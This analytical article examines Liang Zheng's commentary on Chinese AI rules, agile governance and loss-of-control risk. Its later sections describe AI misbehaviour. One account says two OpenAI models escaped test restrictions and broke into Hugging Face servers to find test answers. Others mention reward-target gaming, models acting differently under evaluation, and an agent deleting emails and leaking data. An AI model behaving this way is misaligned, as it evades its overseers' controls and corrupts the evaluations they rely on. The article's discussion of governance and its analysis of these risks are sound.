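# Liang Zheng on Chinese AI regulation and international AI governance

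## Liang Zheng's position and the Chinese AI rules he comments on

Liang Zheng (梁正) is a Chinese scholar of science and technology policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He is a professor in its School of Public Policy and Management and a vice dean of its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). He often explains China's approach to regulating artificial intelligence to Chinese and foreign audiences. China has no single AI law. Since 2022, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has issued narrower rules, most of which cover one kind of online service. Liang comments on these rules as an academic, and his official profiles list no role in drafting them.

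### Training and posts

Liang is an economist by training. He entered Nankai University in Tianjin in 1993, earned his doctorate there in 2003 and taught in its business school, according to Tsinghua University's older profile, *Liang Zheng*. He came to Tsinghua for postdoctoral research in 2003 and began teaching there in 2006. I-AIIG's profile, *LIANG Zheng*, lists his fields as science, technology and innovation policy, the globalisation of research and development, intellectual property and standards, and the governance of emerging technology. He was a Fulbright scholar in 2012 at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology centre that studies industrial performance. Georgetown University's *Liang Zheng*, a profile for a US-China dialogue he joined, also lists shorter stays at Stanford's business school and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition.

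None of this is computer science. When Liang talks about the inner workings of large models he is speaking as a policy scholar, and what he knows at first hand is how states fund, steer and regulate new technology. (A computer-vision researcher publishes under the same name in English, so a search for his papers turns up many technical ones that are not his.)

He has also advised the Chinese state, mostly on innovation. I-AIIG lists him as a former member of the National Innovation Survey Expert Group (2014 to 2017) and of the expert group for the Sino-US Innovation Dialogue (2015 to 2018). He worked on the strategic research behind China's medium- and long-term science plan. According to Tsinghua's older profile, ministries have commissioned research from him, and he has represented China several times at OECD and APEC science-policy meetings. He is also deputy director of Tsinghua's China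 Institute for Science and Technology Policy. By 2023 he was directing the university's Center for AI Governance, according to I-AIIG's *Liang Zheng Visits TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

### I-AIIG and its dean

Tsinghua approved the founding of I-AIIG in April 2020. The institute studies theoretical questions and policy needs in global AI governance, and one of its stated aims is to give "intellectual support for China's active engagement in this arena". Much of its work is bringing people together. It hosts an annual international forum, held at the University of Melbourne in 2025, and runs a youth programme with support from the United Nations Development Programme. In July 2026 I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance co-hosted an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

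*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an outside study of which Chinese bodies could work with other governments' AI safety institutes, recommends I-AIIG as a partner for international cooperation. It suggests CAICT, a think tank inside the industry ministry, for evaluating models, and a committee of the national standards body for standards. I-AIIG also has ties to industry. It wrote a policy paper, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案（征求意见稿）* ("Global AI governance and China's approach, draft for comment"), with Alibaba, which offers generative AI services and so has to follow the rules discussed here.

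The institute's dean, Xue Lan, has a more official role in Chinese AI policy than Liang. Xue directs the National Expert Committee on New Generation AI Governance, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue* and Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026). The government office in charge of carrying out China's AI development plan set up the committee. In June 2019 the committee released eight principles for responsible AI, *新一代人工智能治理原则* ("Governance Principles for New Generation AI"), which it had drafted after expert discussion and an online call for suggestions. The last principle is agile governance, which means regulating through early, limited rules and revising them often. In September 2021 the committee issued a set of ethical norms, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The science ministry (科技部) announced the norms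 in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021).

Xue heads the body behind both documents, but Liang has no recorded role in either of them or in the binding regulations. I-AIIG does not list him as a member of the committee, and the expert groups it lists for him dealt with innovation. He may have had influence in less visible ways, since research that a ministry commissions can shape a rule without the researcher being named, but this is a guess about how such systems work and isn't based on evidence about him.

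The closest thing on record to Liang drafting rules is a 2026 initiative, without legal force, in which Chinese science organisations set out principles for governing AI internationally. CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* counts him among the experts involved. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* calls him the director of I-AIIG, a post Xue holds, and the same mistake appears elsewhere. In interviews, Liang says "we" when he describes Chinese policy, as in "we have always stressed" small, quick steps. He means the country, or at most the policy community, so the word is not evidence that he drafts policy.

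### Where his views appear

Liang has published in peer-reviewed journals including *National Science Review*, *Journal of Informetrics* and *World Economy*, where readers can check his claims against the method and evidence. But most of his public comments on AI rules are in interviews, newspaper articles and talks, and much of the English-language material is in Chinese state media.

Liang's fullest recent statement is a long question-and-answer piece in Chinese by Wang Meihua (2026), *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* ("When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?"). The overseas edition of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published it in July 2026. Liang accuses some carmakers of blurring the line between driver assistance and self-driving in their advertising, then blaming customers for not reading the manual. He also says Chinese schools teach far too little philosophy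 and ethics. He does not criticize any regulator by name.

*China Daily*, an English-language state newspaper, has published an article by Liang and an interview with him. Tsinghua reposted the article with a Chinese digest, *梁正:中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* (2025) ("Liang Zheng: China is shaping AI governance mechanisms"). The digest is in the university's words, so it is a poor source for quoting him. The interview, *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025), appeared within days of the Chinese premier launching the programme named in its headline. The editors chose the excerpts and added that the views do not necessarily represent the newspaper's.

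CGTN is the Chinese state's international broadcaster. CGTN's *Expert* (2025) reports that Liang praised a Chinese government initiative on a CGTN special programme whose title promoted it. An earlier written interview, CGTN (2024), is more useful because it quotes him at some length and his own school reposted it, which suggests that he accepts the quotations. However, the passages on what the deep synthesis and generative AI rules require are the reporter's background, and someone skimming the page could easily mistake them for Liang's analysis.

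Readers can infer little about Liang's private judgement from his praise of Chinese policy on a state channel, because producers choose guests who suit their message. Such appearances do reliably show which arguments for the policy he is willing to make under his own name. Remarks that complicate the official message are better evidence of his own thinking, since neither the setting nor the question called for them. They appear mostly in the longer interviews.

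His talks reach the public largely through his institute's news pages. In April 2026 he gave the keynote at an online conference that I-AIIG organised with a Barcelona institute of international studies. I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026) paraphrases most of what he said and quotes only one sentence, in which he says that governance "requires a dynamic balance between development and risk prevention". That is close to the standard official formula, and a summary by his own staff would be more likely to keep such a sentence than a rougher one. A feature comparing US and Chinese AI, which I-AIIG excerpts on its website, also quotes him as saying that China defines AI as "an enabler to improve existing industry".

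### The rules in date order

The first of the rules, from March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which services use to choose, rank or push content. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms with the internet regulator, which is known as algorithm filing.

Liang describes this rule as stricter than its text. He told Wang that platforms may not cater entirely to a user's preferences and must push some random content or even opposing views. But Article 12 of the provisions only encourages providers to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar items. Liang thinks the measure may work in the short term, but doubts it can make people reason better without education in critical thinking.

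China's rules on deep synthesis took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the legal term for text, images, audio and video that a machine has generated or altered, including deepfakes. Providers must label such content if it could mislead the public. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited.

**Generative AI, August 2023.** The Interim Measures govern services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The regulator issued them jointly with six other bodies, including the ministries for science, industry and public security. The full text is in 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The measures do not cover companies or universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A business that sells access to its model through a programming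 interface counts as a provider.

When training models, providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Their services may not generate content that Chinese law prohibits, including incitement to subvert the state, violence, obscenity and false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report the content to the authorities. Regulators may ask where the training data came from, how large it is and how the algorithm works.

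Article 3 sets out the general approach of the Measures. The state is to give equal weight to development and security (安全, which also means safety) and to practise classified and tiered regulation, in which duties vary by the type of service and its level of risk. The Measures leave it to the responsible departments to define the tiers.

The Measures also rely on the two earlier rules. Article 12 refers providers to the deep synthesis provisions for labelling. Under Article 17, services that can shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions. Penalties come mainly from the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws don't specify a penalty, the authorities can warn a provider, criticise it publicly, order corrections and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. The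 Measures set no fines, which is one practical drawback of regulating by ministerial rule without an AI statute.

Since September 2025, separate measures have made the labelling duty more exact. AI-generated content needs a hidden label in the file's metadata and, in the cases the rules specify, a label that people can see or hear. Liang counts labelling and tracing among the new tools that deepfakes made necessary. He thinks existing law already covers many other harms, because injuring someone or violating their rights is illegal whether or not the offender used AI.

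China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the amendments, which took effect at the start of 2026, include an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting basic research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. This put AI into a national cybersecurity law for the first time, but the article is a statement of policy and gives companies no detailed new duties.

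**Human-like AI services, July 2026.** The newest rules in this sequence cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, such as companion chatbots.

Liang told Wang that, besides these rules, the internet regulator had issued dozens of lesser documents in recent years, on algorithms, generated content, labelling and security review. He said these let officials respond quickly to a common problem, and that firmer measures follow once the parties broadly agree. He gave the measures on facial recognition as an example.

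### A comprehensive AI law

As of December 2026, China has no comprehensive AI law, although the government says work on one will speed up. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work toward drafting such a law, and scholars soon published their own proposal. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, examined that proposal in its *Forum* (2023).

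Enthusiasm then cooled. In April 2025 Zhou Guangquan, a senior legislator and dean of Tsinghua's law school, told a Beijing forum that he saw no immediate urgency. According to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025), he was also reluctant to borrow the EU AI Act's risk-based approach.

The official position had changed by the summer of 2026, when China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China intended to accelerate AI legislation. On 4 November, a day after a press conference by the state planning agency, the business news outlet Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) that China intended to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, and noted that the country still had no unified AI statute. Two days later the legislature's standing committee closed its session, having adopted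 laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee's only vote on AI ratified the agreement on a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

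## His case that regulation helps AI develop

According to Liang, people in China's AI industry complain that they are already developing slowly and that new norms will slow them further. He disagreed, telling CGTN in March 2024 that regulations and standards "are not restricting the development but helping the industry develop better". For the industry, he said, "if there is no such red line, the risk of its development is greater".

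### The red-line argument

Liang argues that companies face greater risks when there are no clear limits on what they may do, and that regulations and standards set those limits. He concludes that regulations and standards help the industry. This follows only if knowing the limits saves companies more than they spend on complying, and he doesn't argue that it does.

He also doesn't say what kind of risk he means. It could be legal risk, where a company builds a product and the authorities then decide it is unacceptable. Angela Zhang, a law professor, recounts in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese app stores temporarily dropped the news app Toutiao in April 2018 because of inappropriate content. China's rule on recommendation algorithms didn't take effect until 2022. Zhang also describes the crackdown on Chinese technology companies between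 2020 and 2022 as so erratic that it unnerved investors and deterred new entrants. Clear rules published in advance would have made both episodes less of a shock.

Or he could mean the risk of an accident that sets back a whole industry. Chinese carmakers expected the government to approve certain self-driving systems in 2025 and were preparing to mass-produce cars with them. That March, three university students died in a Xiaomi car that was using its assisted-driving mode, and regulators slowed the approvals, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026). Liang's complaint about carmakers' advertising fits this kind of risk.

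The first premise is plausible on either reading. But if the risk is legal, much of it comes from the state, so a published rule removes some of the uncertainty that the authorities created for companies.

### Agile governance

Liang wants regulators to draw such lines through agile governance, the last of the 2019 principles and an idea closely associated with his dean, Xue Lan.

Xue explained the reasoning to the podcaster Kaiser Kuo in 2026 (Kuo published the transcript in *Agile Governance*). Regulators normally study a problem thoroughly, consult experts and the people affected, and try to leave no gaps. By the time they finish, AI has changed, so Xue thinks they have to move fast and accept that their rules will be incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. He also wants regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies.

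Liang develops this argument at most length in a journal article funded by a national AI research programme. In *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* ("Improving the soft-law governance of AI"), Zeng Xiong, Liang and Zhang Hui (2024) distinguish hard law, which the state enforces, from soft law, which it doesn't. They count technical standards, ethical codes, industry pledges and government guidelines as soft law.

They give three reasons why hard law can't govern AI alone. First, making it requires a long formal procedure, and amending it is difficult. ChatGPT reached 100 million active users in two months, far less time than it takes to make most statutes. Second, government agencies apply hard law from above, with little participation by anyone else. Third, it has to specify in advance who owes which duty, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. Soft law can serve as a trial, and the state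 can turn the norms that work into binding law.

Agile regulation is in some tension with the red-line argument. A red line is useful to a company because the company can plan around it, but an agile rule may change while the company is still training its model. The article suggests a way to resolve this, which is to put settled matters into hard law and leave the changing details to standards and guidelines, but that works only if the standards and guidelines are good.

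### Standards, ethics review and particular rules

The article's evidence suggests that many Chinese efforts at industry self-regulation have little effect. Megvii, Tencent and Alibaba all set up ethics committees, but Liang and his co-authors found no published review cases or transparency reports from any of them. Industry pledges tend to repeat principles already in the law. One national internet association had issued dozens of pledges and appeals, but rarely heard from companies that these were useful.

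They are just as critical of how China makes technical standards. Industry insiders discuss a draft among themselves and invite public comment only once it is nearly final, which leaves small companies with little say. Established companies can use a standard to keep out competitors. Laws and standards are also inconsistent. The 2021 rules on car data count heart rhythm as biometric information, but the national biometrics standards do not, so a carmaker relying on the standards could misjudge its legal duties.

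They propose several remedies:

- Laws should adopt the terms and technical measures of existing standards.
- Ethics review should have a legal basis, so that companies can't use ethical principles as cover for avoiding regulation.
- Ethics committees should publish their cases and an annual report.
- Industry bodies should submit their norms to regulators, who would strike out any that break the law.

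The authors also warn government agencies against using soft law to impose hard regulation while skipping the legislative procedure. This remark about state power is sharper than anything in Liang's broadcast interviews, and it is in tension with his praise in 2026 for the internet regulator's many lesser documents.

The article calls on China to speed up AI legislation, arguing that soft law achieves little without hard law behind it. Liang endorsed this position before official enthusiasm for a law cooled in 2025. *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), a 2026 essay in the journal Twenty-First Century, warns that a law organised as a list of dangers would let anxiety drive regulation and would ignore differences in what AI systems can do.

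**Labelling.** After the Interim Measures came out, the platforms Zhihu, Douyin and Xiaohongshu wrote their own rules for labelling AI-generated content and built tools to apply them. Liang and his co-authors expected such practices to become an important source for national standards. They would like agile governance to work this way, with the regulation setting a general duty and the companies that must carry it out testing the details.

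The authors conclude that traditional liability rules leave gaps, because many companies may train, adapt and deploy the same model, and its workings are hard to trace. Liang's later view that existing law already covers many AI harms is compatible with this, because a law can prohibit a harm without settling which of several companies must pay for it.

**Tiers of risk.** The article questions whether regulators can still judge risk by looking at each use separately, because the same large model can have many uses. Yet in April 2026, according to I-AIIG's summary of his keynote, Liang described China's approach as increasingly "institutionalized, scenario-based, and systematic", apparently with approval. That description is accurate. Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A panorama of China's AI regulations"), a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, go through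 the rules one type of service at a time and consider the system largely complete. The summary is too short to show whether Liang has changed his mind or thinks that regulating by use is good enough while standards for models catch up.

The tiers have been slow to arrive. The Interim Measures called for classified and tiered regulation in 2023. Mok (2026) reports in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* that the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee was still asking for comments on a method for grading AI applications in July 2026.

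Self-driving is further along. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites it and financial AI as cases in which local pilot projects led to national standards, which is close to the sequence Liang and his co-authors recommend.

### Development and security

Liang (2025) puts the case for development most strongly in a newspaper article, *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, where he writes that China stresses that "the failure to achieve development constitutes the greatest insecurity". He is presenting his country's position, with evident approval, and discussing the needs of poorer countries, but the principle matters for domestic regulation too. If a country is less secure without AI, then any rule that delays AI makes it less secure, and regulators have to weigh that against the harm the rule prevents.

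Taken literally, "greatest" would mean that every other danger is smaller, including loss of control over AI. Liang can't quite mean that, since he warns in the same article that AI could outpace regulation with catastrophic consequences. His 2026 phrase about a "dynamic balance" between development and risk prevention means that regulators should weigh both, but it doesn't cover what they should do when a useful product is also dangerous.

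He doesn't expect rules to do all the work of development. A brief news item from March 2026, GMT8 Press' *Tsinghua University's Liang Zheng* (2026), reports him as recommending moderate subsidies, innovative policies and more opportunities to try AI in real settings, in order to lower the cost of adopting it. (The item misprints his name, so it is a weak source for his exact words.)

### From the 2023 draft to the Interim Measures

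The rules on generative AI are a good test of the red-line argument, because regulators published a strict version and then a milder one. The Cyberspace Administration of China released the draft on 11 April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final text followed in July. The law firm Han Kun (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* ("The Interim Measures compared with the draft"), set the two side by side. These were the main changes:

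| Subject | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public in mainland China has no access |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
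| Repeated violations | Provider must prevent them within three months, for example by further training | No deadline |
| Security assessment before launch | All public services | Only services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

Some of the draft's requirements were technically impossible to meet, since no provider could guarantee that a language model's output would always be true. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at the same firm, wrote in 2023 that the revisions drew on comments from industry and the public and took better account of such technical limits. They expected the research exemption to considerably reduce compliance costs while a model was still in development.

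The New York Times reports that the draft would have set Chinese companies back by months because it required training data to reflect "core socialist values", but the draft applied that phrase only to generated content. It did require companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which would itself have been difficult for a model trained on the open internet.

These events support agile governance fairly well. Regulators moved early, listened to the companies and corrected the text within about three months. The events give less support to the red-line argument. The companies had complained that strict rules would slow them down, and the regulators largely accepted the complaint. The changes between April and July helped the industry mostly by removing duties.

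Liang could answer that the final rules are still better for companies than none. A laboratory that doesn't serve the public now has a written exemption, whereas before August 2023 it had to guess. I think this is right, but it only supports the claim that clear and achievable rules help, which is narrower than the claim he made to CGTN. The final text also commits the state to sharing computing power and opening up public data, which is direct help but has little to do with drawing a red line.

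### Compliance costs, gaps and political limits

When the AI company Zhipu sought a stock-market listing in Hong Kong, it warned investors that complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations was a substantial burden. It said it couldn't be sure that regulators would always find it compliant, and that a failure "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences", according to the filing, quoted in The New York Times. The warning bears on two parts of Liang's argument, because compliance costs money and a company that has read all the rules may still not know exactly what they allow.

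The filing shows that the burden exists but not how large it is, and companies going public have good reason to list every possible risk. Zhipu's listing still valued it at more than $6 billion. The newspaper also reports that the industry's main worry has been access to advanced chips, so regulation is probably not Chinese companies' biggest obstacle. Liang can fairly say that the rules have not stopped the industry from growing. To show that the rules helped, he would need evidence that companies did better with them than they would have without them, and he offers none.

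Angela Zhang agrees that Chinese AI law helps the industry, but her explanation should trouble Liang because she thinks the generative AI rules and various local AI laws offer the public little protection. In her account, they mainly signal that the state wants AI to grow and help coordinate the agencies and companies involved. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, which gives it little reason to be strict. She expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but also to leave regulatory gaps that could lead to accidents or even disasters.

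If Zhang is right, the rules leave companies exposed to the danger that Liang's red line is supposed to remove. His best reply is that under agile governance, regulators expect gaps and fill them. Since Zhang wrote in 2024, China has tightened its labelling rules and regulated companion chatbots. But filling a gap after the harm is visible is too late if the first accident is very serious. In the Xiaomi case, regulators became more cautious only after three people had died.

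China is much less lenient about political content. The Interim Measures kept the draft's requirement that generated content uphold core socialist values. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told The New York Times that China's rules focus on information control and data protection, while California's law requires companies to plan for AI that escapes human control. The political scientist Chen Daoyin said China's AI companies would have to learn to "dance with shackles on" in a South China Morning Post article that The Star carried in April 2023.

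Xinhua (2026) uses the same image in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and control"), which denies that keeping AI safe and controllable puts shackles on it. This is close to what Liang said two years earlier. Neither he nor the state news agency separates limits that prevent accidents from limits that protect the Communist Party, and the case for the first doesn't apply to the second. Liang could say that a written political rule is at least easier to follow than an unwritten one. That is true up to a point, but nobody can fully predict what a chatbot will generate, so even a careful company may break a written rule.

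The Star quotes an analysis by Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du, also of Carnegie, that compares China's algorithm filings with model cards, the short public documents in which some developers describe a model. Model cards usually report how well a model performs for different groups of people, so that outsiders can look for bias. The Chinese registry emphasises security assessment, and companies submit one filing to the government and another to the public. Citizens have no part in evaluating bias, and the government alone defines security and risk.

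Liang has a partial answer in the 2024 article, where he and his co-authors propose that small companies, technical experts and the public help write standards, and that ethics committees publish their cases. This would give outsiders more information. But when an industry norm conflicts with the law, they would have regulators review and correct the norm, and they propose no independent body to review the regulators.

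## His view of the risk that AI escapes human control

In his March 2024 interview with CGTN, Liang warned that a large AI model "may act against human beings". He called this an "uncontrollable risk" because scientists cannot yet explain AI's emergent abilities, which are skills that nobody designed but that appear as models grow.

He described three kinds of AI risk when he spoke to Wang in July 2026. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, and his example was loss of control. Secondary risks come from how people use it, and include a wrong diagnosis by a medical algorithm, a faked video and a chatbot that explains how to make explosives. Derivative risks are wider social effects, such as lost jobs.

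Deepfakes and fraud are therefore secondary risks, since someone intends the harm and the model does what it is asked, whereas uncontrollable risk requires no malicious user. Autonomous weapons are harder to classify, and Liang did not elaborate when he listed them beside deepfakes and fraud in his 2025 newspaper article. A weapon that picks its own targets may do exactly what its commander wants, in which case the objection is that a machine decides whom to kill. It is uncontrollable in Liang's sense only if it attacks people its commander did not intend it to attack.

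Other Chinese experts differ from Liang on what counts as loss of control. Zhang Weiwei, a security researcher whom Wang interviewed for the same article, discusses autonomous weapons as part of the problem. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS), found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. It proposes two dimensions: a system stops following its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. Liang warns about the first and proposes a remedy meant to prevent the second.

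### The black box, the monkey and the zoo

His 2024 argument has four steps:

1. A large model is a "black box", meaning that nobody can see what inside it causes its behaviour.
2. Since its emergent abilities can't be explained, it may act against people.
3. It is a different kind of intelligence, so people cannot tell it what is good for them, any more than they can tell a monkey what to do.
4. People therefore have to confine it: "You can only put it in the zoo or make some restrictions compulsorily."

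The third step of Liang's argument, as he states it, is the weakest. A monkey doesn't understand speech, but a language model can discuss human interests at length. The difficulty is getting it to act on them. Xue Lan, Liang's dean, co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science*, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, which Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management (2024) republished with a Chinese translation. Xue and his co-authors explain that developers train AI with a reward signal that usually fails to capture everything they want, so the system may pursue the literal target instead of the intended result. Liang's third step would be stronger with this explanation, because a model can understand an instruction and still have learned to pursue something else.

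The zoo comparison has a different problem. Zoos work because the keepers are cleverer than the monkeys and build cages that monkeys can't open. If AI surpasses people, it may be better at escaping than they are at containing it. In 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who chairs I-AIIG's academic committee, described AI as the more powerful side, calling it "a new species that is many, many, times more powerful than we are", according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

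In July 2026, two OpenAI models got around the controls on them during a test of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had relaxed their safety restrictions for the test but barred them from direct access to the internet. The models used a vulnerability to get online, inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong Yan (2026) recounts the incident in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, and compares the models to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

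Zheng Youde (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* ("Preventing AI 'loss of control': how China and the US can cooperate"), cautions that individual breaches in particular tests don't prove that AI in general is out of control. That's fair, since OpenAI had asked the models to hack, and they went further than it intended. But they did get past a mandatory restriction, and they did so without being smarter than people at everything.

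Liang's conclusion is easier to defend if the restrictions apply to developers. A government can forbid a company from building or releasing a system, and the ban doesn't depend on outwitting the system afterwards. In 2026, he moved towards the view that restrictions should apply to developers.

### Whether the black box justifies restrictions

In July 2026, Liang still saw large models as black boxes. He told Wang that their use had outpaced theory, and that people can't explain why the models understand, generate and reason so well and so attribute it to "emergence".

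That is now too strong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of its models. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, it answered Sacramento. They also found one cause of hallucination, which Liang says basic research might explain. By default the model declines to answer questions about people, but a familiar name can switch this off even if the model has little information about the person.

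However, the method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tracing one answer about Dallas is also much easier than predicting what an agent will do over thousands of steps. This research does not refute Liang's more modest claim that nobody can guarantee AI will act entirely as people intend.

A lack of explanation doesn't by itself justify compulsory restrictions. Doctors have long prescribed some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials showed that the benefits outweighed the harm. Liang's own favourite comparison, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, supports the same conclusion. He told Wang that it flew long before anyone knew why it could, and that engineers could design truly safe aircraft only once the theory arrived decades or even a century later. (He exaggerates the delay. The Wrights measured lift in a wind tunnel before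 their first powered flight, and mathematicians worked out the basic theory of lift at about the same time.) Nobody banned flying in the meantime, and people tested aircraft and learned from the crashes.

Liang needs two more premises to show that not understanding AI models justifies binding limits on them: that testing can't rule out the danger, and that the first accident might be too serious to learn from. Xue and his co-authors supply both. They write that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it is absent, and that an advanced system might behave differently when it is being evaluated. They also warn that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. With these premises, the case for binding limits is fairly strong, and it would remain so even if researchers explained much more about how models work, because a well-understood system can still be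 dangerous.

### Catastrophe, agents and red lines

Liang gave his strongest warning in his 2025 article. He wrote that AI capabilities were growing exponentially, that large models were becoming more autonomous, and that without new frameworks AI could outpace regulation, "leading to catastrophic consequences". He wanted immediate action to keep AI from spiraling out of human control. But he did not describe how a catastrophe would happen or estimate how likely it was, and he proposed a coordinated global framework with no specific limits on the most powerful models. He also wrote in the article that failure to develop is the greatest insecurity, which Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, identifies as a long-standing Party phrase.

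By July 2026 he was citing evidence of the risk, telling Wang that some large models had that year shown signs of finding vulnerabilities on their own, attacking systems and even improving themselves. He said that models might train themselves in future and that "we" still lacked effective means of response. He named no model or incident, but this is a franker admission than anything he told CGTN.

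One of the two remedies he proposed for inherent risk is basic research, including explainable AI, to understand how opaque AI systems work. He conceded that this understanding may come late, as he thinks aerodynamics did.

The other remedy is to set red lines. He compared AI to gene editing, where authorities prohibited the editing of reproductive genes before anyone knew the consequences, but left open the option of going further once techniques and understanding had matured. This is a much better model than the zoo because it restrains the people who make the technology and requires them to wait until they know more, even if no harm has occurred.

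A ban in advance also differs from the agile approach he recommends elsewhere in the interview. The two are compatible if regulators reserve red lines for irreversible harms and handle everything else in small, quick steps. Liang doesn't say this explicitly, but his sorting of risks by origin comes close to it.

He doesn't say what the AI equivalent of editing an embryo would be. Editing a reproductive gene is a recognisable act that regulators can define and laboratories can refrain from, but a training run that produces a dangerous model may look just like one that produces a harmless model. A red line for AI therefore needs a measurable trigger, such as a level of hacking skill or a degree of self-improvement, and he doesn't suggest one.

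He is more concrete about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Early in 2026 an agent nicknamed "the lobster" became very popular in China, and Liang says it sometimes deleted important emails or leaked information. He thinks governing agents mainly means settling who is responsible and controlling what each agent has permission to do. He holds users mainly responsible for how they set permissions, but says developers and providers must also answer for the product. He considers the risks fairly manageable in an office, but unbearable in self-driving, financial trading or medical diagnosis if nobody has taken precautions.

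This is sensible for ordinary accidents. It helps less with uncontrollable risk, because liability works only if someone is left to pay compensation and someone is left to receive it, and because OpenAI's models got past the kind of permission that Liang wants to control. He also accepts that keeping AI under control doesn't always mean that a person can step in at any moment. He says that when a car does most of the driving, people generally can't intervene, and the system and vehicle bear the main responsibility. He expects surgical robots to reach a similar stage.

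### Xue Lan's more detailed position

Xue divides the risks similarly but ranks them. In a *People's Daily* interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy, he called loss of control the most concerning of three types and said it had already begun to emerge. He thinks humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems. He also came much closer than Liang has to offering a usable red line when he identified a stage "that must be avoided", in which AI keeps improving itself without any human engineers.

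Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026) ("As AI races ahead, how do we hit the brakes?") reports that in August 2026 Xue said he would consider drawing such lines with technical standards similar to the international safety rules for nuclear non-proliferation. He added that people fully understand what nuclear weapons do, while much about AI is unknown. This is an obstacle because inspectors need to know what to look for.

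The *Science* paper has the most detail, although Xue was one of many authors and the wording can't be credited to him alone. The main proposals were:

- Strict requirements should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and relax if progress slows.
- Outside auditors should be able to examine the inner workings of frontier models from the start of development.
- Developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers do, and governments should set those limits.
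- Regulators should be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems that show worrying abilities.

Liang's public remarks on loss of control include nothing like these. He wants compulsory limits but doesn't say at what level of capability they should begin, who should test the models, whether a company must prove its model safe, or who could stop a training run. The format may explain some of the difference, because a newspaper interview leaves less room than a scientific paper. But Xue, also in a newspaper interview, named self-improvement as a red line.

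### What Chinese institutions have done

Chinese official documents have called for human control of AI since at least 2021, when the expert committee chaired by Xue included this principle in its ethical norms. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, repeated the demand in October 2023. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Sheehan notes that this call appeared in a passage on disasters and biosafety, and infers that the leadership was thinking of large-scale threats to the public. The document did not specify the threats or the powers that regulators would have.

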